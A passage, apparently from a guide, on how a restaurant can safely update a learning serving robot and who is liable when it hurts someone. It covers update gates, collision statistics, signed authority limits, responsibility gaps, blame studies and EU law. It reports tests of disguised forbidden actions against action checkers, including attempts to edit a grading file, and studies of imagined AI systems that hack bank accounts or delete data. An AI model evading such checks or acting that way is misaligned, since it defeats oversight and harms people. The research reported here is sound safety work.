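Small permitted losses can add up. If a gate allows a 10% loss each night, a robot that loses that much five nights in a row keeps only 59% of its original score. Comparing each update with the first version can still miss large losses. In Ma and Wu's example, success on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, still within five points of the starting rate. They therefore make an accepted version the new standard of comparison whenever it has been shown to be at least as good as the old one.

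Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from faults that the checks before release miss. A manufacturer can send it to a few robots before the rest. A restaurant with one robot can try it on a quiet afternoon, with empty plates and a waiter nearby, before using it for Friday dinner. The robot's memory needs checking at the same time, because what it recorded about the old policy's weaknesses may be wrong for the new one. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) verifies new policies before adopting them and revises these memories whenever the policy changes.

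Testing updates in simulation is easy, but an update can score well because of the simulator's mistakes. Ma and Wu built a simulator using only gentle pushes, so it was wrong about hard ones. When they searched 256 candidate updates for the one that scored best in simulation, the simulator overestimated that update's success rate by about 42 percentage points. Running new tests in the same simulator didn't help, because they repeated the same mistake. The final check has to take place in the real restaurant, or at least use data from the restaurant that wasn't used in the learning.

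### A gate that admits nothing

A gate that rejects every update will never admit a harmful one. Ma and Wu argue that this perfect record is misleading and that a fair report must also count missed opportunities. These are occasions when at least one available update met the required standard but the gate admitted no update that met it. The table shows how several rules performed over 32 runs of their pushing simulation, with a limit of 2,000 test attempts for each update.

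| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success | Earlier success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Train on the newest task and accept everything | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Rehearse old tasks too and accept everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Cautious gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |

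The cautious gate performed exactly like a frozen robot. It used a standard statistical method that makes little use of how rarely the old and new versions differ. In one of Ma and Wu's worked cases, with three comparisons, it would need 25,374 attempts to rule out a five-point loss on old tasks, even if both versions always behaved identically. The paired gate runs both versions from the same starting situations and counts how often one succeeds where the other fails. If they never differ, it can rule out the same loss after 702 attempts. Showing that the new version is better may take many more attempts.

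In the simulation, the best result came from rehearsing old tasks without a gate. This doesn't justify removing the gate from a restaurant robot, because the simulation used a one-step task with easy lessons and its robot couldn't hurt anyone. The result does suggest that a manufacturer should improve how its robot learns before building a stricter gate. Buyers should ask how many good updates a gate has admitted, even if it has never admitted a bad one.

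### How much one night can prove

Suppose the restaurant wants to show that the robot hits somebody on fewer than one delivery in 1,000. If the true collision rate is *p*, the chance of *n* deliveries without a collision is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of *n* deliveries without a collision would be below 5%.

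The robot carries 400 dishes a night, usually two at a time, so it makes about 200 deliveries.

| Deliveries without a collision | Time needed | Upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Part of an evening | About 10% |
| 200 | One day | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | Five days | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 15 days | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | More than four years | 0.001% |

The restaurant therefore needs 15 days without a collision to support its claim, and a single collision would extend that to about 24 days. But if the robot changes every night, each version makes only 200 deliveries, and the upper bound on its collision rate never falls below 1.5%. A version that hits somebody on 1% of deliveries, ten times the limit, still has a 13% chance of finishing the night without a collision. The 30-attempt test in the gate experiment could detect a large drop in average performance, but it would provide almost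 no evidence about rare injuries.

These figures also hold only if the deliveries are independent, staff notice every collision and conditions stay the same, so fifteen quiet days in January aren't good evidence about collisions during a school holiday.

The simplest solution is to update the robots less often, perhaps once a month, so that each version can build up a record. Running the same version on many robots builds that record faster. Identical robots in 15 restaurants make 3,000 deliveries in a day, but if each robot learns separately, those deliveries no longer count toward a single version's record.

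The engineer can also compare the two versions on recorded trips. The new version's collision rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the share of trips on which the two behave differently. Suppose the old version has made 3,000 deliveries without a collision, and the new one makes the same choices throughout 3,000 other recorded trips. Allowing for chance in both samples, the upper bound on the new version's collision rate is about 0.25%. This bound is looser than 0.1%, but the engineer can calculate it before the new version makes any deliveries. If the versions differ on 60 of the trips, the engineer at least knows which situations to test.

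### Limits within which the robot may learn

Fixed limits on a robot's choices can reduce the new evidence that learning requires. Suppose the software may only choose among six routes, each of which has passed a test of 3,000 deliveries at a fixed top speed. The robot's overall collision rate is an average of the rates on the six routes, however it mixes them, so it can't be higher than the rate on the worst route. The robot can then learn every night without restarting its safety record.

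The argument fails if a route becomes more dangerous at the times the robot learns to use it. The aisle by the play corner may be safe at three o'clock and full of children at six. The restaurant should approve routes for particular hours, and leave this aisle out when children are likely to be there. The learning software should not be able to change the robot's speed, its stopping distance, or the rules on allergies and alcohol.

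Somebody also has to check that the limits work without disabling the robot. The team that tested the update gate built a safety layer to block forbidden movements. It cut violations by 98% to 100% on five of six simulated tasks, largely by stopping the robot. The team had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, and a programming error made the layer check a point the arm never occupied. Even after the team supplied the correct position, the layer cancelled the whole movement on 75% to 100% of steps.

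No task succeeded with the layer on, but only one had succeeded without it, in 2% of attempts, so this is limited evidence that the layer stops the robot from completing tasks. The researchers had measured violations but had not checked whether the robot finished its work. The restaurant can avoid this mistake by testing that the robot completes a delivery everyone agrees is safe and refuses one that crosses a limit.

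### Letting only a signature widen the limits

A fixed limit is worth little if the robot can loosen it, yet the restaurant will sometimes have good reason to loosen one itself. The "governable individual" proposed by Qin and colleagues is a robot that may become more capable without limit, but may gain authority only through a signed change. It would work roughly like this:

1. The restaurant writes down what the robot is for, what it must never do, what authority and skills it has, what it may remember, and who may update it.
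2. Software computes a hash of this document. Anyone can compute it again later to check that nobody has altered the limits.
3. A gate outside the learning software examines every action the robot proposes and works out what the action would do, whatever the software calls it.
4. If the effect is within the limits, the robot acts and records it. If not, the gate refuses.
5. To widen the limits, an authorised person signs the change with a digital key. This produces a new hash and a permanent record. Narrowing them needs no signature.

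The robot could therefore learn by itself that the terrace is quick at lunchtime. It would need a signature before it started using the staff corridor or raised its own top speed. A new body or a new supplier for its AI model would also need a signature.

The team's companion report, *Governed Individuation*, proves that the chance of the robot ever exceeding its authority is at most the sum of the chances that the checker misjudges an action, that something bypasses the gate, and that somebody forges the hash or signature. What the robot has learned doesn't appear in the sum. A robot that learns something completely wrong may become useless, but it can't give itself more authority.

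The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the checker. At five decisions a second over a 12-hour day, the gate would make 216,000 checks. If each check had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error that day would be about 19%.

The experiments tested software, not moving robots. The researchers made 32 attempts to disguise forbidden actions, such as reaching a protected file under another name. A checker that examined only names let 75% through. Two more thorough checkers let through 50% and 25%, and one that traced what each action touched as it ran let none through. In the code-repair tasks, the gate blocked every attempt to edit the grading file. On one task, one model repaired the code in 12 of 12 runs with the gate and nine without it, but each model failed every run of its worst task, with or without the gate. Blocking all 32 disguised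 actions is encouraging, but the researchers chose the attacks themselves, and even a random sample of 32 with no failures would leave an upper bound of about 9% on the failure rate.

They also tested two simpler alternatives. Small models that had learned rules from earlier refusals proposed fewer forbidden actions on new tasks, but scrambled versions of the rules worked about as well or better, so the models had probably become more cautious in general. The other was to detect a changed model by questioning it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24 questions, so the test wouldn't have detected a supplier swapping one for the other.

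Qin and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. No checker can judge every possible action correctly, so a working system has to restrict the robot to kinds of action that a checker can follow. A manager who has to sign too often will stop reading what she signs. The limits may also be too tight or too loose. The researchers' main example is a system they built themselves, and they know of no demonstration that follows one robot through its whole working life.

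The physical checks are the biggest obstacle for a restaurant. Software can check whether an action writes to a file, but it is much harder to predict whether passing an object at 0.8 metres per second will hurt somebody. On Friday, the robot had permission to use the aisle by the play corner and had classified the child as a chair, so the gate would have let it through. The signed document would have helped the parents by showing who had approved that aisle, but only a better limit or a better test could have protected their son.

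A restaurant can adopt the sensible part of the proposal now. It can keep the limits in a file that the learning software can't change, and require approval from two named people, one from the restaurant and one from the manufacturer, before anyone widens the limits.

### Removing what one person taught

Rollback is a crude remedy when one person has taught the robot something bad. If a waiter has spent a month teaching it to avoid guests he dislikes, restoring the version from before his first shift would also erase everything his colleagues have taught it since.

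In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) used simulated robots and scripted users to study how to remove one user's influence from what a robot has learned. The simulation let them rerun the robot's whole history without that user to see what it should have become. When users corrected the robot by taking full control, the researchers could match that result, within the random variation of training, by restoring the robot to its state before the user's first session and repeating everyone else's training sessions in their original order. Deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest all at once worked less well, mainly because it lost the order.

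None of the methods fully worked when users only nudged the robot while it kept moving. A nudged movement is partly the robot's own, so if the bad waiter has already shaped how the robot moves, its movements will still partly reflect his influence when his colleagues nudge it. If the robot is going to learn from staff corrections, the restaurant should have staff take over completely when they correct it.

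Ignoring the person from now on may not be enough either. In one test, the robot had picked up a harmful user's preference for one of two gaps in a wall. After eight more rounds of training with users who all preferred the other gap, 15% of the habit remained, because the software was still rehearsing the old corrections. Rehearsal keeps the robot from forgetting what it has learned, including bad lessons. Deleting the old corrections reduced the remaining habit to 2%.

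Identifying which user caused a problem is less certain. Repeating the training without each user in turn identified one clearly harmful user among three in 85% to 95% of runs. When six users simply had different tastes, the method's ranking of their influence matched the true ranking only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), about as well as counting each person's corrections. Agia has developed a different method that traces a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations it learned from. A manager can use such results to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't discipline a waiter based on a ranking.

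### Telling people that the robot has changed

People who have worked with the robot for a month know how it behaves, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. A waiter who expects the robot to pass on the left may step into its path if the update changes that. His trust is also based on the old version's record, which doesn't establish that the new version is reliable.

Before their shift, staff should be told what the robot will do differently. "From tonight, the robot uses the terrace aisle until six o'clock, and it has made 40 deliveries there" is more useful than "Version 4.3 improves navigation" because a waiter learns where to look and how much evidence there is. People will stop reading if the manager announces every adjustment, so she should announce only those that affect a consequential decision, a place where people stand, or a habit that somebody relies on.

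Most guests don't need to be told when the robot's behavior changes, but staff should tell a blind regular who knows its usual route when he arrives. Passers-by will never see a notice, so a change that is safe only if people know about it isn't ready for use. If the robot has treated people unfairly, such as a family it always served last, the restaurant should tell them what the robot had learned and what has changed, even if they never complained.

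### Explaining a decision by an earlier version

By the time the parents ask on Monday why the robot drove past the play corner on Friday, its routes and rules may have changed. If asked, the robot would use Monday's routes and rules to explain Friday's choice, and might truthfully report that it never uses that aisle. The explanation has to come from Friday's decision log and a saved copy of Friday's software.

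If nobody saved a copy of the robot's policy, an engineer may be able to rebuild it. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, repeating the recorded training updates in order, with the same data and the same random settings, reproduced the policy exactly. A restaurant should keep copies of the policy as well as the training records, because an engineer can't rebuild it this way if any of those records are lost.

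The engineer can then run Friday's scene through both versions, so the manager can give the parents a complete answer: "On Thursday night the robot learned that the aisle past the play corner was quicker. On Friday it mistook your son for a chair. We have closed that aisle to it, and the new version stops when we replay the same scene." If the new version doesn't stop, she has to tell them so and take the robot out of service. The restaurant remains accountable for the old version even after replacing it.

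Keeping old versions can conflict with a request to be forgotten. Pathak and Krishna note that the training log, and every copy saved after a person's first session, still contain that person's influence. They advise deleting both once the engineer has removed that influence from the robot's current version. That would also destroy the evidence about Friday. Where the law allows, the restaurant should seal the versions involved in an open complaint, delete the others, and keep a signed record of what it deleted and why. If Friday's version can't be recovered, the manager can still tell the parents what the log shows, but she can't claim to know what the robot would have done at a lower speed or with a different rule.

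## Who is blamed, and who should answer, for what a robot does

The manager may be able to show the child's parents exactly how the accident happened but still not know whose fault it was. The robot learned the route past the play corner by itself, and it can't pay a doctor's bill.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who turned to philosophy, described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

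1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict how it will behave.
2. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can do both.
3. A learning machine keeps changing, so its maker and operator are in principle unable to predict what it will do.
4. They therefore can't be morally responsible or liable for it.
5. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

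When an ordinary machine hurts someone, it is usually clear where to look for fault. If a waiter pushes a trolley into a guest, he is responsible, and if the trolley's brakes fail without warning, attention turns to whoever made or maintained them. A learning robot can hurt someone even when its brakes work and every waiter is doing his job, so it is less clear where the fault lies.

The argument applies to only part of Friday's accident. Nobody could have known on Wednesday that the robot would favour the aisle past the play corner two days later. But a person had set the 50% limit for stopping, and that limit would have been the same in a robot that never learned anything. Blaming the whole accident on learning would excuse whoever set the limit.

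The argument also requires more foresight than blame usually does. We blame a driver who hits someone while reading messages, even though he couldn't have predicted whom he would hit, or when. Suppose that each night the robot's learning settles at random on one of six equally likely routes, one of which passes the play corner. The manufacturer can't predict tomorrow's route, but the chance that the robot will favour the play corner at least once in 30 nights is 1 − (5/6)^30, or 99.6%. The manufacturer should therefore have expected this kind of accident, even though it couldn't have predicted the date.

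### Replies to the argument

A common reply is that the manufacturer and the restaurant are responsible because they chose to put a learning machine among people, knowing it would change in ways they couldn't list. This works well for Friday, because they let the robot learn from travel time alone and didn't put the play corner off limits. It would work less well if they had tested every change and limited the routes, and the robot had still hurt someone in a way nobody had reason to expect. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that, just as nobody does when a well-maintained tyre bursts, but in both cases whoever chose to run the risk can still owe the victim an explanation and compensation.

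Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and rejects the assumption that technology creates such a gap. Kiener (2025) accepts that AI makes responsibility difficult, but sees an abundance of it, with many people responsible for the same harm. For Friday's accident, they could include the engineer who set the limit at 50%, the product manager who made travel time the only goal, and the restaurant manager who let the robot change its routes unchecked. An abundance of responsibility describes the accident better than a gap does, but it wouldn't help the parents much if each of the three referred them to the next.

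Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, because machines can relieve people of choices that have no good answer. Deciding whether to refuse a guest a drink is a small example, since wrongly serving and wrongly refusing both hurt somebody. Leaving the decision to a robot would spare a waiter an unpleasant choice, but somebody would still have to set the robot's threshold, and a guest it wrongly refused would have nobody to argue with.

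Another option is to make the machine itself answerable. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, note that a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm when the owner is out of reach. They suggest something similar for AI agents, mainly those without an identifiable owner. The restaurant's robot has an owner, a manufacturer and a business that directs it. If a court sold the robot for 5,000 to help pay a 40,000 injury claim, the family would still need to pursue the companies for the remaining 35,000.

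Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts replies to the responsibility gap into those that doubt it exists, those that accept it without much worry, and those that treat it as a serious problem. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the debate corresponds to much older disputes about responsibility. If they are right, learning more about robots won't settle it, and the restaurant needs arrangements that work whichever view is correct.

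It helps to split the problem up. Some philosophers distinguish four gaps, of which Matthias's argument mainly concerns the first.

| Gap | How it could appear at the restaurant | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody fairly deserves blame | The robot passes every reasonable test, then learns something harmful that nobody had reason to expect | Better limits and tests, and compensation that doesn't depend on blame |
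| Moral accountability: the people involved can't explain their part | The manager can't say why the robot took that aisle | Decision logs, replays and training |
| Public accountability: outsiders can't get an answer from the organisations in charge | The manufacturer won't discuss the 50% limit | Published findings and outside access to the log |
| Active responsibility: people don't see preventing the harm as their job | The manager and the manufacturer each assume that the other checks new routes | A named person with the time and power to check them |

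The restaurant may never fully close the first gap. It can close the fourth before opening night, for the price of an afternoon's meeting.

But knowing who is responsible doesn't make them answer for what the robot does. Almost 20 years after his paper appeared, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the solution is to confront big technology firms such as Google and Apple, along with rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". A restaurant with one leased robot has little power over the robot's manufacturer, and a waiter has even less.

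### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

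The waiter on shift is an obvious person to blame because he had a stop button and, according to the log, pressed it 0.8 seconds after the robot hit the child. But it would be careless for a report to conclude that staff failed to stop the robot in time, since only three seconds passed between the robot's choice and the collision, and the waiter couldn't have told from its movement that it had mistaken a child for a chair. The manager should ask whether he had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm, and whether an ordinary colleague would have prevented it. If not, he isn't responsible for the collision just because he had a button that could limit the damage.

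The allergy check can have the same effect more slowly. A wrong allergy dish reaches the waiters about once every 25 nights, so if they catch 90% of these, they miss one about every 250 nights. The waiter who misses it may have been as careful as her colleagues. By accepting a 90% catch rate, the restaurant accepted that some waiter would eventually miss one, so it shouldn't treat her as the cause.

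Waiters can still be at fault for actions they control, such as filling a soup bowl to the brim or sending the robot down an aisle the manager has closed.

### Whom customers blame

When service goes wrong, customers seem to hold a robot less responsible than they would a human employee, and to hold the business more responsible if it used a robot. In *Robots or frontline employees?*, Belanche, Casaló and colleagues asked 331 Americans to imagine checking in at a hotel with either a person or a Pepper robot at reception. After a failure, participants rated the robot's responsibility at 3.09 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for the person. They rated the hotel's responsibility at 4.42 with the robot and 4.12 with the person. When the service succeeded, neither difference was statistically significant.

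In a second experiment, 229 people read about poor service in a restaurant. The waiter was a person, a robot that repeated fixed tasks, or a robot that could learn.

| Average rating after the failure | Human waiter | Fixed robot | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter's responsibility, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.01 | 3.89 |
| Restaurant's responsibility, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.99 | 3.84 |
| Chance of the same thing happening again, out of 7 | 5.43 | 6.25 | 5.94 |

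Belanche and colleagues advise businesses to tell customers that their robots learn from failures. There is little evidence that this helps a business avoid blame, because the restaurant's scores for the two robots (3.99 and 3.84) didn't differ significantly. It would also mislead guests about most serving robots on sale, which seem to learn little by themselves. The participants were judging bad service rather than an injury, and parents whose son was burnt by a robot may react very differently to being told that it is still learning.

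Even calling a machine a robot may soften complaints slightly. *Call It Robot* reports two experiments, one about a hotel check-in and one about a restaurant order, each with 374 people in the analysis. Half the participants read about a robot. The others read about a check-in machine at the hotel or an iPad with an automatic cart at the restaurant. People thought the robot had more of a mind of its own, and after a failure this raised their ratings of the business by an estimated 0.10 points out of 7 for the hotel and 0.17 for the restaurant. These are ratings of the service, which may not match blame. In the hotel experiment, the label's effect apart from this perception was −0.11 points, which would cancel the gain but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A manager therefore shouldn't expect the name to protect her business.

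The robot's apparent identity might also affect who gets blamed. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) makes a philosophical argument about this and reports no new experiment. In one study it cites, people blamed a robot about as much as the surroundings when researchers presented it as non-autonomous, and almost as much as a human partner when they presented it as autonomous. Another found more blame for partners who seemed to have less agency, so the evidence is mixed. In a third, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same.

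Stedtler and Leventi worry that faulty robots with stereotyped identities will shape expectations about who should put mistakes right, and that people from disadvantaged groups will be blamed more if they don't meet those expectations. For example, a restaurant robot that keeps apologising in a woman's voice might make guests expect the same of waitresses. Whether expectations of robots carry over to people is the least certain part of the argument, and they call for more research on it. The restaurant can easily reduce the risk by giving the robot a neutral voice and sending complaints to the manager instead of the nearest waitress.

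### Adding the developer

Service experiments usually leave out the company that made the machine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) includes the maker in some of its stories. Participants in Britain and the United States read about an AI system, not a robot, that hacked bank accounts, and then rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100.

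| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| The user orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI chooses hacking, and the developer had skipped proper security tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

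When the AI chose the crime, adding a negligent developer to the story cut the user's score from 50 to 36, even though the user in that version also left the AI unsupervised, which ought to have counted against him. The AI's score didn't change significantly. Participants rated each party separately, so the scores in the last row can add up to 187. That total is closer to Kiener's abundance of responsibility than to a responsibility gap. The experiment can't show how people would judge a developer that had tested carefully, because both developers in the stories had done something wrong.

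The researchers also swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a person chose to hack the bank. That person received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. In another experiment, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the crime and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame score fell from 50 to 28. An accident report that describes the restaurant robot's map, scanner and planner as separate actors might therefore make the restaurant look less responsible, even though its conduct was the same.

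### When the machine can't take the blame

A court can't hold an AI system itself at fault, so jurors who blame one have to put that blame somewhere else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied where it goes, with 199 American adults acting as jurors online. The cases involved no robots. They concerned generative AI, which produces text, sound and other content and can also carry out tasks on a computer. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

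- A fan shares fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them made with AI. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that kidnappers have her.
- A man gives his friend an AI system's diet plan and adds his own advice to fast. The friend ignores the plan's warning about kidney disease and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for other people.
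- A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes another business's data from the server they share.

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear fault, reminded them of their earlier answers, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. The AI company had both developed and deployed the system, so in the restaurant it most resembles the robot's manufacturer. The user, who gave the AI a job, is more like the restaurant or the waiter.

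Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Whether participants did so had little connection with how much they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel. Some said the AI hadn't taken enough care, while others gave it some of the fault but added that it could only do what the company allowed.

In the case of the novel, three participants each first assigned 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. In their second answers, they dealt with the AI's 15% in three different ways. The last column assumes a rule that reduces the victim's compensation by his own share of the fault.

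| What happened to the AI's share | Author | Company | Editor | Most the author could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company took all of it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| The author and editor took more than all of it | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the judgments. In 71 of these (73%), the victim, the user or both received noticeably more fault once the AI was off the list. The extra fault went only to the victim in 23 judgments, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. But the 71 include judgments by people who only scaled up the remaining shares, like the second participant. Leaving these out reduces the figure to 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%.

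The higher figure matters if the company should take on the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues present arguments for that view without fully committing to it. The lower figure is better evidence that people came to see the victim or user as more at fault. It may still include some noise, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

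The researchers also wrote the kidnapping and diet cases so that the company didn't cause the harm, which could make it reasonable to move the AI's share to somebody else. However, about 72 of the 97 judgments came from the other two cases, in which the company had contributed to the harm. All participants had a university degree and decided alone, whereas real jurors vary more and discuss the case.

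If the same thing happens with robots, a family that hears "the robot did it" should worry that some of the robot's share of the blame could later move to the child who was standing in the aisle, or to the waiter who loaded the soup, which would make the waiter a moral crumple zone.

In the last stage, participants learned how their percentages would turn into money. Under some rules, the amounts changed abruptly at a threshold. For example, one rule gave nothing to a victim with at least half the fault. Only 10 of 258 judgments under such rules crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only gradual rules. People who crossed it and explained why didn't mention the rule or its effect on the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to receive something, and gave the same reasons as before. Another assumed the user had been given a reassurance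 that the story never mentioned, and raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the whole award.

This is weak evidence about jurors because there are so few cases. But a manager who has to decide after an accident whether her restaurant or the manufacturer should pay has a much stronger motive to find facts that suit her. She should agree with the manufacturer beforehand on how to split the cost.

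### Naming people in advance

Nguyen and colleagues also found that participants tended to assign more fault to a party that should have prevented the harm and could have done so. When two parties had caused harm unintentionally, the one with more of these features got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. A restaurant can settle both points before opening night, by giving somebody the duty to prevent each kind of harm and the power to do it. For each consequential decision, the manager and the manufacturer should:

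1. Describe the decision and its worst likely error in one sentence.
2. Name the person who can change it. She needs the password or contractual right, and time to use it.
3. Name the person who must explain it, to whom and how soon. He needs access to the log.
4. Name who pays first, and agree how the companies will divide the cost once they know the cause.
5. Name a deputy for each person, and have everyone sign.

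For the example robot, the result could look like this. The real version would have names and telephone numbers in place of job titles.

| Decision | Who can change it | Who must explain it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to yield to a child | Manufacturer's safety engineer, for the stopping limit; restaurant manager, for closing an aisle | Manager within a day; safety engineer within a week | Restaurant first; manufacturer refunds its share |
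| Which table to serve first | Restaurant manager, within the fairness rule | Shift manager, the same evening | Restaurant |
| Whether to hand over an allergy dish | Restaurant manager, who sets the waiter's check | Restaurant manager, at once | Restaurant first, never the waiter; manufacturer refunds its share if the robot skipped the check |
| Whether to refuse another drink | Shift manager | Shift manager, in private and at once | Restaurant |
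| Which routes to learn | Restaurant manager and manufacturer's release engineer, who must both approve new ones | Release engineer, with a replay, within a week | Restaurant first; the two companies then split the cost equally unless one broke the agreed limits |

Suppose the child's treatment and other immediate costs come to 3,000. The restaurant pays straight away, so the family doesn't have to wait for the two companies to agree on who is responsible. If the contract makes the manufacturer cover 80% of the cost of any harm caused by its fixed settings, and the investigation finds that the 50% limit caused the harm, the manufacturer refunds the restaurant 2,400. The contract divides the cost between the companies but doesn't reduce what the family can legally claim.

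The waiter is not in the table's "who pays" column because he didn't choose the robot, set its error rate or decide how many dishes he would have to check on a Friday. He still has to do the allergy check properly, and the restaurant can retrain or discipline him if he doesn't.

### How such a table fails

The most common fault is probably naming someone who lacks the power to act. If the table says that the restaurant manager controls the stopping limit, but only the manufacturer can change it, the table makes her a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for what she can't control. She can check for this before signing by asking to have each setting changed and changed back that afternoon.

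Naming two people in one box of the table can be as bad as naming no one. The manager may approve a route because she assumes the release engineer has tested it, while he may approve it because he assumes she knows where the children sit. The table should list what each of them checks. She could confirm who uses the aisle and at what hours, and he could confirm that the robot has passed its tests there.

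An accident can also involve several rows of the table. Friday's involved a stopping limit, a learned route and possibly an overfilled bowl, which isn't in the table. Each person named could truthfully say that somebody else was responsible for the main cause. The restaurant therefore needs a rule that, until the investigation is over, its manager answers the family and the restaurant pays, whichever row turns out to matter. Afterwards, the manager should add any decision that the table missed.

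A table of names goes out of date quickly when staff change often, so the manager should review it every few months and after every major software update. The manufacturer may also close, or sell its robots to a company that has never seen the agreement. Insurance, or money that a third party holds for claims, is therefore safer than the manufacturer's promise.

Signing the table can also make people less honest. An engineer whose name is beside the stopping limit may hesitate to report that it seems too high, especially if the last person who reported a problem lost a bonus. The companies should judge him on whether he reported the problem and acted on it, and should not treat his signature as an admission of fault for everything in that row.

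The manager can find several of these weaknesses by having a friend call the restaurant on a quiet Monday, pretend to be a parent whose child the robot has hit, and ask why it didn't stop. If nobody who can read the log has called back by Tuesday evening, the table needs more work.

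## Legal duties and liability when a robot hurts someone

In March 2024, a serving robot knocked over a child under four who was running through a restaurant in Chaozhou, in southern China, and cut the child's left brow. The People's Daily article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) reports that the restaurant paid some of the medical costs and didn't charge for the meal, but couldn't agree on compensation with the family, who then sued for just over 10,000 yuan. The family argued that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch her child. The court found that the restaurant hadn't proved it had met its duty to keep guests safe and that the guardian had also been careless, and it held the restaurant liable for 50% of the loss.

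On 14 November 2026, a boy collided with a serving robot in Pocheon, South Korea, and hot beef-rib soup spilled onto his arm, causing second-degree burns. According to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026), security video shows him walking towards the robot, glancing back and walking on without facing forward. He has left hospital, but doctors want to monitor the burn for a year. As of 29 November, his guardian was discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and was reportedly also pursuing a criminal complaint. The guardian argues that the restaurant should have used lids or guards, or put hot dishes on a lower shelf.

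Neither account describes what the robot's sensors detected. Without that information, people can argue about signs, lids and parents, but not about whether the robot should have stopped. A family seeking compensation can claim that the restaurant was careless, that the robot was defective, or both. The two claims require different evidence, and a parent's carelessness can affect them differently.

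### Claiming against the manufacturer in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, entitles people to compensation for harm from a defective product without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It counts software as a product and protects "any natural person", so a bystander hurt by a defective robot has the same right to compensation as the customer it was serving.

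The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU product rules normally apply such dates to each individual robot, not to the model. If the hypothetical restaurant's robot was first placed on the market in November 2026, it is still governed by the 1985 directive, which gives families much less help with evidence. The restaurant should ask the supplier to confirm the date in writing.

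Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A family sues under that national law and generally can't rely on the directive alone against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, people there may therefore have to wait before they can use the new rights.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Of the harms that the robot's four choices could cause, it therefore covers a child's burn or an allergic reaction, but not the humiliation of a guest wrongly refused a drink. A family whose table always comes last would have to rely on laws on discrimination or consumer rights.

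The family can claim from the manufacturer and, if a defective component caused the problem, from that component's maker. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. A leasing company that supplies the robot is probably a distributor, which would make it liable if the family can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the leasing company doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

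When several companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost. No contract can reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, so a notice at the door telling guests to keep clear of the robot at their own risk wouldn't protect the manufacturer. If every liable company has gone out of business, the directive allows but doesn't require a country to compensate the family from a special scheme.

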